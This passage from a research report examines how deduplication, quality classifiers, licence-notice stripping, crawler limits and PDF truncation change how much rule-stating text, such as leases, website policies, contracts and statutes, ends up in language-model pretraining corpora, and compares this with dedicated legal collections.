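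FineWeb therefore deduplicates only within each snapshot. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

The two methods affect policies very differently. The table assumes that each policy appears unchanged in all 96 snapshots and that the program finds every copy. The last row gives Penedo and colleagues' totals for comparison.

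| Text | Kept when each snapshot is separate | Kept when all snapshots are together |
|---|---|---|
| A policy written for one site | 96 of 96 copies (100%) | 1 of 96 (1%) |
| A template policy on 1,000 sites | 96 of 96,000 copies (0.1%) | 1 of 96,000 (0.001%) |
| An original article in one snapshot | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| All text, in tokens | 20 of 36 trillion (56%) | 4 of 36 trillion (11%) |

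A policy written for one site gains share of the dataset under FineWeb's final method, which keeps all its copies while removing 44% of text on average, but loses share under the global method, which keeps 1% of its copies against an average of 11%. A template policy loses much of its share under both methods. Whether deduplication raises or lowers the share of rule-stating text therefore depends on the method and on how many policies come from templates, which nobody has counted across a crawl.

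Few pages can have been in all 96 snapshots. Penedo and colleagues tested a rule that kept one document per web address, and it cut FineWeb from 20 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. Measured by tokens, the corpus therefore held each address about 3.6 times on average. A company's terms of service may well stay at one address longer than most pages do, in which case the corpus would hold more copies of them than average, including old versions the company has since replaced.

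*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how the choice changes the mix of text. For this multilingual corpus, the team switched from deduplicating each crawl separately to deduplicating all crawls together, except in English, Russian and Chinese. More than 20 language datasets drew at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia in the previous release, but only seven did in the new one. The most frequent kinds of text changed from blogs and encyclopedia articles to news reports and sales descriptions. Oepen and colleagues credit deduplication for much of this, though the new release also drew on far more crawl data. They give no figure for legal text, but policies, like Wikipedia articles, stay online from one crawl to the next.

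### What the largest clusters contain

Developers who inspect large clusters of duplicates often mention legal documents. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that duplicates are common among boilerplate, template pages and policy documents that several sites reuse, and that some documents recur millions of times. It gives policies that differ only in the company's name as an example of what near-duplicate matching should find. The AI company Zyphra reports that large clusters in its Zyda-2 corpus usually hold low-quality material such as repeated advertisements and templates for licence agreements.

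Zyphra also plotted the sizes of the remaining clusters in other corpora. In an educational subset of FineWeb, the number of clusters fell sharply at sizes above about 100 documents. Deduplicating 96 snapshots separately would produce roughly this pattern, since each snapshot can contribute one copy. Zyphra thinks quality filtering also contributed.

Neither team counted clusters by type of document, and counts of repeated phrases give mixed evidence about which types are repeated most. *The Pile* (2021) counted every 13-word sequence in Common Crawl. The most frequent were rows of dashes, asterisks and exclamation marks, which occurred up to 11 million times, followed by fragments of page code, forum menus and text from Amazon's advertising programme. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found much the same among 10-word sequences in several corpora. It also found that about half of the documents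 in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) includes pairs of matching sentences in English and another language, for training translation systems. For the languages with the most data, the most common phrases in these pairs came from hotels and legal notices. Sites that publish in two languages are often international businesses, so this is weaker evidence about the web as a whole.

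Phrase counts also measure something different from clusters of documents. A row of dashes can recur millions of times across otherwise unrelated pages, which MinHash would not remove. A privacy policy may match thousands of others almost completely without containing any phrase frequent enough to top the list. The observations by Liu and colleagues and by Zyphra are therefore better evidence about deduplication than phrase counts, although they are only general descriptions. Duplication also affects collections made up entirely of legal text. *SaulLM-7B* (2024), which describes a language model for law, reports heavily duplicated documents in its sources and 30 billion tokens left after cleaning.

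### Licence notices in code

Developers of code corpora remove some rule-stating text because it is repetitive. Programmers often begin a file with a comment saying who owns the code and what others may do with it. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenCoder* that more than 15% of code files started with copyright notices. They judged the notices "highly repetitive and irrelevant to the coding tasks" and deleted them from the opening comments. *Steel-LLM* (2025) lists a ready-made tool that removes an opening notice if it contains the word "copyright".

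Some of these notices only claim ownership and state no rule, such as Huang and colleagues' example, "Copyright Intel Corporation (C) 2014-2016". Others name a licence or print its conditions. *License Compliance in Open Source Cybersecurity Projects* (2026) examined 151,187 files from 334 software packages and found that 43% had both copyright information and a reference to a licence, while 16% had copyright information alone. Nearly three quarters of the files with copyright information therefore also referred to a licence, and a tool that deletes the whole opening comment would often delete that reference too.

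Few distinct rules are probably lost this way, because thousands of files repeat the same small set of licences. One full copy of each would preserve the wording. But Huang and colleagues kept only programming-language file types, which would exclude many of the separate text files where projects store their full licence. Their model would then have to learn licence terms mainly from web pages.

Ordinary deduplication removes far more code than this. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of files were exact copies of others, and kept the version with the most stars (a measure of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub) and the latest changes. Their near-duplicate step removed another 6%. It used 16 groups of 128 hashes each, so by the formula, two files must be about 98% similar before a match becomes likely. FineWeb's settings would treat many more files as duplicates.

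*UltraData-Code* (2026) lists licence screening and near-deduplication among the usual steps in building a code corpus. A project's licence can therefore determine whether its code enters the corpus, even if the licence text is left out.

### What the hundredth copy teaches

The general case for deduplication is strong. Lee and colleagues found that over 1% of the text models generated without a prompt was copied word for word from their training data. After deduplication, models produced memorised text a tenth as often. Repeated text also wastes training, because another copy of a clause the model already predicts well changes the model very little. If the model gives each next word of a standard clause a probability q of 0.999, the penalty −log q is only about 0.001 per word.

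Near-copies differ where someone filled in the template. In "The tenant must give two months' notice", a model may give one, two and three months equal probability before it sees the number. Its penalty there is about 1.1, roughly a thousand times the penalty on the standard words. Most of what a model can still learn from the hundredth lease is in these filled-in details, and deduplication discards them along with the standard wording.

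Some of that variation is useless to a model, since nothing in a lease predicts the tenant's name. Other terms depend on one another. A lease that bans pets is less likely to require professional carpet cleaning after a pet leaves, and a lease with a longer fixed term may include a right to end it early. Comparing many versions of one template is a good way to learn these connections and how a single "not" affects the surrounding clauses.

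Too many copies of a standard clause could also lead a model to misread contracts. A model that has memorised the usual notice period may apply it even to a lease that sets a different one. Deduplication might reduce that error, so removing copies of a clause does not necessarily make a model worse at interpreting obligations.

FineWeb's experiments cannot settle the question, partly because the models trained on only 350 billion tokens from a pool of 20 trillion. A policy with 96 copies in the pool would have appeared in that sample fewer than twice on average, whereas a model trained on the whole pool would encounter all 96. Liu and colleagues take a more cautious approach by recording how many duplicates each document had, which lets later users restore some copies. They point out that people repost good articles as well as boilerplate, so a high count alone does not show whether a text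 is worth repeating.

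## Quality classifiers and the share of legal notices they keep

Many developers use a quality classifier's score to decide which texts are worth keeping. There is no agreed definition of quality, so the scores depend on the examples developers use to train the classifier. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured how two well-known classifiers change the mix of text in a corpus. Both kept a much smaller share of legal notices than of text in general. This is the most direct evidence of selective removal, though it covers only what corpora contain and not what models learn from them.

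### Ratings of educational value

FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates the ratings of a much larger language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Penedo and colleagues gave that model 460,000 web pages and asked it to rate their educational value from 0 to 5. Their prompt told it to add up points:

1. One point if the page has some basic information relevant to educational topics, even among advertisements.
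2. Another if it deals with matters relevant to education, even if it does so superficially or in a disorganised way.
3. A third if it is coherent, suitable for teaching and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
4. A fourth if it is clearly written and highly useful for teaching up to grade-school level, like a textbook chapter with exercises.
5. A fifth if it is outstanding for teaching at that level, easy to follow and free of anything complex or non-educational.

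Penedo and colleagues stressed school-level knowledge so that the model would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

Rating all of FineWeb with Llama would have cost too much, so FineWeb-Edu uses a small model trained on 410,000 of Llama's ratings. The small model converts each page into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the page's content, and then uses a linear formula to turn those numbers into a score. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages whose score rounds to 3 or more. On 50,000 pages held back for testing, the small model reproduced Llama's decisions at this cut-off with an F1 of 0.82.

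A lease would probably earn one point or none, because it covers nothing on a school curriculum and seldom explains its own terms. A page that teaches teenagers how renting works could earn three for explaining what a deposit is and why landlords ask for one. The prompt gives no points for precision or completeness, which matter most to someone relying on a lease.

Most other pages fail too. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found a mean score of 1.19 in a random sample of 100,000 FineWeb pages. They also note that the embedding model can take in only 512 tokens at a time. A long contract's score may therefore depend on its opening, which often contains little more than names, addresses and definitions.

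### Resemblance to a reference set

The other classifier, DCLM-fastText, comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building pretraining data. The team trained it to distinguish about 200,000 examples of text they wanted from about 200,000 random web pages. The wanted text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with AI-written responses, and from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Wettig and colleagues describe this reference set as mostly conversations with GPT-4. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) contrasts it with the encyclopaedia articles and books that earlier classifiers used as examples of good writing.

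FastText, the software behind the classifier, considers only which words and pairs of neighbouring words a page contains. In simplified form, each word or pair has a weight, and the classifier averages the weights to get a number s. The probability that the page belongs with the wanted text is then

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and the team kept the 10% of pages with the highest probabilities.

*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) calculated how individual words affected a page's score. "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "assistant." were among those that raised it most, while "Posted", "Comments" and "See" were among those that lowered it most. A lease rarely contains any of the words that raised the score, and it may use "See" in cross-references such as "See clause 14".

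Even a classifier that made no mistakes would give legal text such as a lease a low score. Suppose one kind of page makes up a share a of the reference set and b of the random web pages. Since the two training sets are the same size, the score for a page of that kind would be a / (a + b), the probability that it came from the reference set. If terms of service were 0.06% of the reference set and 0.6% of the web pages (the first figure is invented), their score would be 0.06 / 0.66, or 9%. Carefully and carelessly drafted terms would both score 9%, because the score depends only on how common terms of service are in each set.

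*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports signs of this problem in a classifier trained the same way. Many of the pages the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and other writing that is not in question-and-answer form, as low quality.

Benchmark scores supported the DataComp-LM team's choice. Models trained on the selected text scored 41.0 on the project's main set of benchmarks, compared with 35.7 when the team used Wikipedia as the reference set and 38.7 when they kept the original reference set but selected the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10%.

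### Sorting pages by topic and format

To find out what such classifiers remove, Wettig and colleagues gave each web page one of 24 topic labels, such as health, politics, or crime and law, and one of 24 format labels, such as news article, tutorial or legal notice. Under their labelling instructions, a research paper about legal issues does not count as a legal notice. The format label therefore comes close to separating text that states rules from text about rules, which a topic label cannot do.

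A page's topic is only weakly related to its format. Wettig and colleagues measured the connection at about 0.10, on a scale from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for labels that determine each other. When they grouped pages automatically by the similarity of their embeddings, the groups matched the topics (0.46) far better than the formats (0.13). The shrinking cluster of business, finance and law pages in FineWeb-Edu came from this kind of grouping.

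Wettig and colleagues trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate labels from two language models. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a very large model, labelled 80,000 training pages, and a smaller model supplied a million labels for an earlier round of training. The classifier makes some mistakes, but it needs little enough compute to run on a whole corpus.

Page-level rules and deduplication reduced 1.6 trillion Common Crawl tokens to a base corpus of 200 billion. After the base corpus was labelled, two selections of 30 billion tokens were then made from it, each 15% of the total. One contained the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored highest, and the other contained those that DCLM-fastText scored highest.

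### What happened to legal notices

The table shows how much of the base corpus and of each selection some of the formats made up.

| Format | Base corpus | FineWeb-Edu selection | DCLM selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Technical documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
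| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news and announcements | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Before filtering, legal notices made up 0.6% of 200 billion tokens, or about 1.2 billion. In the FineWeb-Edu selection, they made up 0.2% of 30 billion tokens, or about 60 million. The FineWeb-Edu classifier therefore kept about 5% of legal notices, compared with 15% of all text. DCLM-fastText kept about 30 million tokens of legal notices, or 2.5%.

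The published shares are rounded, so 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. Wettig and colleagues also give the ratio of each format's share after filtering to its share before, apparently calculated from unrounded shares. For legal notices, the ratio is 0.3 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.2 with DCLM-fastText. Allowing for rounding in these ratios, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept between 3.8% and 5.3% of legal notices, and DCLM-fastText kept between 2.3% and 3.8%. Both ranges are far below the 15% kept overall.

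Technical documentation and legal notices each started at about 1.2 billion tokens, but FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 480 million tokens of documentation, eight times as many as it kept of legal notices. Documentation and tutorials are full of sentences like "You must restart the server", which von Wright would have called technical norms. Documentation and tutorials together had about 7 times as much text as legal notices in the base corpus, and more than 35 times as much in both selections. "Must" could therefore remain a common word in a filtered corpus even as the proportion of its uses that impose a duty falls.

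FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept a smaller share of user reviews than of legal notices, and a slightly smaller share of spam. DCLM-fastText kept nearly 10% of spam, about four times the rate for legal notices. It mostly made its largest cuts to text that organisations publish on their own behalf, including announcements, product pages and descriptions of themselves. Legal notices fit this pattern, so DCLM-fastText may well be reacting to an official or commercial tone and not to rules as such.

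These experiments also used milder cut-offs than those used for the published corpora. FineWeb-Edu contains about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, and the DataComp-LM team kept 10% of documents. A stricter cut-off would probably widen the gap, since most legal notices seem to have low scores.

### Pages about law

Text about law kept more of its share than legal notices did. The crime and law topic made up 3.1% of the base corpus, 2.2% of the FineWeb-Edu selection and 3.3% of the DCLM selection. Politics, which includes the making of legislation, rose from 7.9% of the base corpus to 8.5% of the FineWeb-Edu selection and 12.4% of the DCLM selection.

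Both quality classifiers remove proportionally more of the text that states terms than of the text about law. DCLM-fastText cut the share of legal notices by around four fifths but slightly increased the share of pages about crime and law. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut the share of legal notices by about two thirds and the share of pages about crime and law by less than a third.

Other topics connected with rules did worse. Finance and business, which covers tax, insurance and regulation, fell from 7.5% to 3.7% and 5.9%. Home and hobbies, which includes renting, fell from 5.9% to 3.0% and 2.4%. These topics also cover investment tips and gardening, so the figures do not show what happened to pages about tenants' duties.

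Quality classifiers probably also remove some detailed writing about law. *Predictive Data Selection* lists the 15 websites that contributed the most text to each of several data selections. OpenJurist, which publishes American court opinions, supplied 0.09% of a random sample of the web. It is missing from the list for FineWeb-Edu, where the fifteenth site supplied 0.06%, so its share must have fallen by at least about a third. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu would therefore have fewer opinions to learn from in which judges quote a clause and decide what it requires.

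### Changing the mix and choosing within it

A classifier can improve a corpus by changing the proportions of different kinds of pages, or by picking better pages of each kind. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues calculated the proportions of topics and formats in each classifier's selection, which they call its implicit mixture. They then drew pages at random to match those proportions and trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on them.

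| Training text | Average score on nine benchmarks | Share of the classifier's gain | Perplexity on held-out base corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the base corpus | 51.6 | – | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu selection | 54.2 | 100% | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions | 53.8 | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM selection | 55.1 | 100% | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's proportions | 52.8 | 35% | 12.5 |

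Most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's classifier came from changing the mix of document types. The share of legal notices fell by only 0.4 percentage points, while that of encyclopaedia-style articles rose by 11.6 points, and the experiment changed all the proportions at once, so the result doesn't show that removing legal notices helped.

DCLM-fastText's results depended much more on which pages it kept within each topic and format. The few legal notices it kept may therefore be unusual. For example, a question-and-answer summary of a site's terms would contain several of the words that raise a page's score, while a conventional lease would not. If they are unusual, the surviving 2.5% would be a poor sample of how people write rules, but nobody has reported what those pages contain.

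The last column gives perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 12.1 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of 1/12.1, or 8.3%. The models trained on the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM selections typically gave it 6.8% and 7.1%, respectively. Both were worse at predicting ordinary web text, even though their benchmark scores were higher.

*QuRating* (2023) suggests that narrow selection causes much of this. Training only on the pages its classifier rated highest for educational value raised perplexity from 8.96 to 11.22, and training only on the lowest-rated pages raised it to 11.23. Both selections left out too much of the variety in the wider corpus.

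An overall perplexity score is almost useless for detecting whether a model has become worse at predicting legal notices. Suppose its average penalty on them rose by 1, which would cut the typical probability of the correct token by nearly two thirds. Because legal notices make up only 0.6% of the text, the overall average penalty would rise by 0.006, and a perplexity of 12.10 would become about 12.17. The rises to 14.7 and 14.0 show that filtering made the models' overall predictions worse, but they don't show whether the models became worse at reading obligations.

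### What the legal-notices category misses

The base corpus had already gone through page-level rules and deduplication, which removed nearly 88% of the original tokens. The 0.6% is therefore the share of legal notices in the remaining text, and their share of the raw crawl is unknown. If the earlier filters removed legal notices more often than other text, the total loss is greater than these figures indicate. If they instead kept long policies written in full paragraphs more often than other text, some of the later loss offsets an earlier rise in the share of legal notices.

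The category also combines policies and licences with disclaimers. A disclaimer such as "Nothing on this site is financial advice" creates no duty to do anything. The classifiers could have removed mostly disclaimers and kept more of the licences, or the reverse.

Many other rules may fall outside the legal notice category. None of the format definitions mentions statutes, leases or codes of conduct. The labelling model might have classed a statute on a government website as a legal notice, or as an encyclopaedia-style article because it comes from a reputable source and has a neutral style. A school's attendance policy could count as an announcement, and a forum's rules as part of a comment section.

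These possibilities could change the overall result. If the base corpus contained another 1.2 billion tokens of rule-stating text under other formats, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept 15% of them, it would have kept 10% of all rule-stating text, still below its average rate for the whole corpus. It would need to keep 25% of the additional text for rule-stating text to make up the same share of the corpus after filtering as before. That is possible, since the classifier kept about 40% of technical documentation and more than 60% of encyclopaedia-style articles. The measurement is therefore good evidence about website policies and notices, but much weaker evidence about legislation.

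### Style and authorship

Classifiers respond to a page's style as well as its content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the same information. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the mean scores from two classifiers associated with Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus, rose more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of pages went from failing to passing at a cut-off of 3.

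Part of the problem is the ratings that such classifiers imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to use FineWeb-Edu's criteria to rate 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama model, a gap that a classifier would not fix by imitating the model more closely.

The preference for an encyclopaedic style causes a problem when rules are rewritten. "The tenant must give two months' notice" might become "Under the agreement, tenants are required to give two months' notice." The information is nearly the same, but the second sentence reports a duty instead of imposing one. Nemotron-CC used a language model to rewrite some low-scoring pages rather than discard them. Rewriting a contract this way could preserve its content but turn its rules into descriptions of rules.

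Earlier audits examined whose writing the filters remove. *AboutMe* (2024) collected pages on which website owners describe themselves and ran several filters on them, including a copy of the quality filter for OpenAI's GPT-3. Wettig and colleagues summarise its aim as measuring which topics, regions and occupations the filters amplify or suppress. A similar audit could show whether filters are less likely to keep the rules of a tenants' association than those of a bank, but only if it used pages that contain rules.

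### Newer corpora

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labelled 24 trillion tokens of web text, 120 times as much as Wettig and colleagues' base corpus. One of its labels uses their list of formats, so researchers could use this larger dataset to count legal notices and better check what classifiers remove.

The project also applied DCLM-fastText to pages it had already selected by subject. With the same cut-off as the original DCLM corpus, the classifier kept 205 billion of 433 billion tokens on medicine (47%) and 912 billion of 1,742 billion on science and technology (52%). Text that explains a subject can thus have a much higher retention rate than legal notices, though the comparison is loose because the team had picked these pages partly for their reasoning and accuracy.

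Some recent filters are also much stricter. *Olmo 3* kept only the top 2.83% of one special crawl of scientific, educational and general websites. If leases and policies score as poorly on its classifier as on the two that Wettig and colleagues tested, very few would be kept.

Other developers are trying to recover useful pages that a single quality score misses. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, sorted a private web corpus into 200 quality levels with a combination of three classifiers modelled on Nemotron-CC's. They then searched the levels below the top one for pages whose information does not go out of date. Models trained on these pages did better at reasoning and coding than models trained on the top level.

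The same method could miss rules. Varshney and colleagues also tested a filter for content that applies everywhere, and they class local government notices among the most localised kinds of text. The filter improved reasoning and coding but slightly worsened results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which they attribute to the loss of material on subjects such as law and regional history. Most leases, bylaws and school policies bind people in one place, so a filter for universal content would tend to discard them even when they are well written.

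## Rule-stating text outside the web crawl

Filters can only remove text that a crawler has fetched, and crawlers never fetch most contracts. Landlords keep leases in their own files, employers post disciplinary procedures on internal networks, and banks show loan terms to customers who have logged in. The PDF Association's *New large-scale PDF corpus now publicly available*, an industry body's account of PDFs from one crawl, gives private networks, logins, online forms and confidentiality as reasons crawlers miss so many files.

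Nobody knows how much rule-stating text lies outside the web crawl, so nobody can calculate a retention rate for it. The crawl probably over-represents rules that organisations set for the public, compared with rules that two parties negotiated. A shop publishes its returns policy because strangers need to read it, whereas two companies that agree on a price often have good reason to keep the contract private.

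Some public pages are closed to crawlers too. Kandpal and colleagues point to a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) note in *The KL3M Data Project* that Reddit, X and many news organisations have changed their terms to address AI training. A site that blocks a crawler from every page withholds its terms of use and community rules along with all its other text, so blocking could raise or lower the share of rule-stating text in a crawl.

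### PDFs in Common Crawl

Governments often publish statutes and regulations as PDFs, and people usually exchange signed agreements as PDFs too. According to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), PDFs make up about 0.6% of Common Crawl, and earlier pretraining corpora came almost entirely from HTML pages. A statute published only as a PDF would not have entered FineWeb.

Common Crawl also truncated many PDFs. Until March 2025 it kept only the first 1 MiB of any file. It then raised the limit to 5 MiB, and two of its engineers, Nagel and Vaughan, reported that the share of truncated files fell from 25.7% to 6.8% for PDFs and from 2.2% to 0.04% for HTML pages.

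Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured how much text was lost under the old 1 MiB limit. The study used 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, which other researchers had downloaded again in full from the original websites. The limit had cut short 23% of the documents, which held 63% of the text. Foppiano then cut the complete files at 1 MiB and ran two common extraction tools on the fragments. One tool recovered 11.4% of the text and the other 1.4%. Most truncated PDFs yield nothing, because the index that software uses to find each page is missing and much of the page content lies beyond the cut. A pipeline that relied on the crawl would have lost between 55% and 62% of all the text in these PDFs. The 5 MiB limit would still have cut short 6% of the documents, which held 30% of the text.

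Long documents account for most of that text. PDFs of more than 50 pages were 5% of the documents and held 54% of the tokens. Foppiano did not sort the files by genre, but a long act of parliament or a loan agreement between companies is much more likely to exceed the old size limit than a one-page list of house rules. Even short agreements can exceed it if they are scanned, because images take up so much space. At 100,000 bytes a page, a scanned lease would pass the limit on its eleventh page. Foppiano's token counts leave out text that exists only as an image, so they do not include this loss.

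Hugging Face's team tried to recover the missing files for FinePDFs, a corpus made only of PDFs. They had addresses for 303 million truncated files, many on sites that had since disappeared, and obtained 137 million usable PDFs (45%). After adding the PDFs that Common Crawl had stored whole and removing exact copies and corrupted files, they had 1.29 billion. They marked 369 million of these for optical character recognition, which reads text from images. The finished corpus has more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages.

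Hugging Face does not report how much of this is legal text. The most common sources in English include govinfo (the US government's publications site), state legislatures and the legal website Justia. In other languages they include EUR-Lex, which publishes European Union law, and Spain's official gazette. No single source dominates, so it is hard to estimate the total amount of legal text from this list.

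The main version of FinePDFs should retain contracts fairly well. Its quality filter, which the team applied only to English, removes spam and unreadable text, and the rating instructions place forms and administrative documents above the cut-off. Deduplication poses a greater risk to contracts because it compares PDFs from all crawls together, using 32 groups of 10 hashes. If the program compares five-word sequences, as FineWeb's does, it would have a 99% chance of matching two leases that differ in twenty scattered words. A smaller version, FinePDFs-Edu, keeps the top tenth by educational value. Its rating prompt is almost the same as FineWeb-Edu's, so this version probably loses most contracts and statutes.

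### What legal collections contain

Developers can also add legal text directly from courts, governments and regulators. The best-known collection is Pile of Law, which Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled from 35 sources. It contains about 256 GB of mostly American text, or roughly 30 billion words. The documents were already public, but Bommarito and colleagues list the collection's licence as CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which forbids commercial use, so a company would have to gather them again from their original sources.

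The Pile, a general corpus from 2021, includes about 51 GiB of US court opinions from the Free Law Project. The opinions are in the public domain, although copyright complaints have led to takedowns of the Pile as a whole.

The Common Pile is a collection of 7.6 TB of raw public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including US court decisions, federal agency documents and UK parliamentary debates. None of the sources is a collection of contracts, and the cleaning rules strip licence statements from some sources as boilerplate. Kandpal and colleagues trained their Comma models on a selection of about 1 trillion tokens, 1.9% of them from court decisions. For the last 37.5 billion tokens of training, they used only sources they considered high quality, and dropped all the dedicated legal and government collections.

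KL3M, from Bommarito and colleagues, is much larger than Pile of Law, with an estimated 1.35 trillion tokens, and its CC BY licence allows commercial use. About 72% of the tokens (975 billion) come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A typical annual report mostly describes a company's business and finances, but companies attach important contracts as separate documents, and a single filing before a share offering can contain hundreds of attachments. Bommarito and colleagues do not say what share of the filing tokens comes from contracts. If it were 5%, KL3M would contain about 49 billion tokens of contracts.

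The table totals the published counts for each kind of text. The columns are only roughly comparable because a word is usually a little more than one token.

| Kind of text | Pile of Law, words | KL3M, tokens | Comma training mix, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and filings from courts and tribunals | 20.3 billion | 95.3 billion | 19.4 billion |
| Statutes, regulations and other official law | 1.7 billion | 54.8 billion | No separate source |
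| Bills and rule-making documents | 0.3 billion | 24.3 billion | 7.6 billion |
| Contracts | 7.2 billion | Not counted separately | No separate source |
| Company filings, including attached contracts | No separate source | 975 billion | No separate source |

Court opinions are the largest legal category in Pile of Law and the Comma mix, but most of the text in an opinion discusses rules rather than imposing them. A judge sets out what happened, quotes the clause or statute in dispute, and explains how it applies. The order at the end imposes duties on the parties, and in countries such as the US and the UK the reasoning can bind later courts. But the rules in opinions are mostly ones that somebody has broken or disputed, so training data drawn from opinions will contain fewer of the ordinary clauses that never cause a lawsuit.

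Statutes and regulations state rules for everyone in a jurisdiction, but they contain surprisingly little text. KL3M's copy of the United States Code, the main body of federal statutes, has 70 million tokens, and its copy of federal regulations has 139 million. Together they would make up less than 0.004% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's main mix. Most of KL3M's 54.8 billion tokens in this category come from the EU's Official Journal, which publishes notices as well as laws in many languages.

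Contracts state rules for particular parties. Pile of Law has about 1.9 billion words from SEC filings and 5.3 billion from the Atticus Project, which collects contracts for research on contract review. Companies have to disclose a contract to the SEC only if it matters to investors, so a supply agreement worth millions is far more likely to appear than a tenancy agreement for a flat.

### Do these collections replace what filters remove?

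One reply to concerns about web filtering is that legal collections provide better examples of rules than website notices do. This is plausible if we consider only quantity. FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed about 1.1 billion tokens of legal notices from the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied, and Pile of Law's contracts contain several times as many tokens.

Larger corpora need more replacement text. A 15-trillion-token corpus with the same proportions and the same filter would lose about 86 billion tokens of notices. Pile of Law's contracts would replace only about a tenth of that loss, though KL3M's filings might well replace all of it.

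The reply is much weaker when we compare texts of the same kind. Pile of Law has only 50 terms-of-service documents, which total about 275,000 words, or about one three-thousandth of the amount of text in the notices the classifier removed from the smaller corpus. Credit card agreements add 13.8 million words, which is still under 2% of the amount removed. Neither KL3M nor the Common Pile lists a separate source of consumer terms.

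Copyright helps explain the gap. Bommarito and colleagues accept a document if it never had copyright, has entered the public domain, or has a licence that allows wide enough reuse. US federal documents meet the first condition, and the researchers accept company filings under the third because of disclosure law and the SEC's terms. A gym's membership terms are privately written and the gym has probably never licensed them to anyone, so they would usually fail all three conditions.

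Several other kinds of rule-stating text remain thin:

- **Workplace policies.** None of the three collections has a dedicated source. Pile of Law's 160 million words of decisions from the US labour board probably quote some employers' rules, but mainly those that led to disputes.
- **House and club rules.** These have no dedicated source either. Pile of Law includes 54 million words from Reddit's legal advice forums, where people describe problems with landlords and neighbours. This is text about rules, and the people asking for advice may have misunderstood them.
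- **Law outside the United States.** Pile of Law has 257 million words from EUR-Lex and about 51 million from Canadian courts and the European Court of Human Rights. KL3M adds 2.1 billion tokens of UK legislation to its EU text. Many countries restrict the reuse of government documents more than the US does, which makes their law harder to include.

A larger multilingual collection does not necessarily fill the gap in jurisdictional coverage. *Common Corpus* (2025) has about 2 trillion tokens in several languages, and its developers criticise similar open collections for serving only English speakers. But the languages in a corpus are a poor guide to the jurisdictions whose rules it includes. For example, a corpus could contain many Spanish-language novels and newspapers but no Mexican leases.

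PDFs may contain more of the rules of small organisations than legal collections do. Many of the top English sources in FinePDFs are file-hosting services, including those of GoDaddy and Squarespace, which sell websites to small businesses and clubs. The hosted files could include membership rules, staff handbooks and tenancy forms as well as menus and brochures. Someone would have to classify a sample to find out.

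Even if the quantities of text matched, a model might learn different things from a bank's loan agreement than from a hostel's list of rules. The loan agreement has defined terms, long conditions and two parties with lawyers, while the hostel's list contains a dozen short commands, and guests have to work out the exceptions. Training experiments would be needed to show whether training on one kind of text improves performance on the other.

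Outsiders cannot check how much rule-stating text from outside the web crawl went into the leading closed models, because the developers do not disclose their training mixtures. Even for Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose weights anyone can download, Penedo and colleagues reported in 2024 that very little was known about the pretraining data. Bommarito and colleagues note that many model developers have signed licensing deals with copyright holders. Some of those deals could cover legal databases or private contracts, which would make public collections a poor guide to what closed models were trained on.

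## Filtering as a missing-data problem

Text that states rules can be missing from a training corpus because a filter deleted it or because no crawler reached it. Statisticians face a similar problem when people skip survey questions or drop out of medical trials. Whether they can correct for the gaps depends on why the data are missing, and often much less on how much is missing. We can apply their methods to a corpus by treating each page as a survey respondent and each filter as a cause of non-response.

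### Three reasons for data to be missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, which, for a corpus, differ in what determines a page's chance of being kept.

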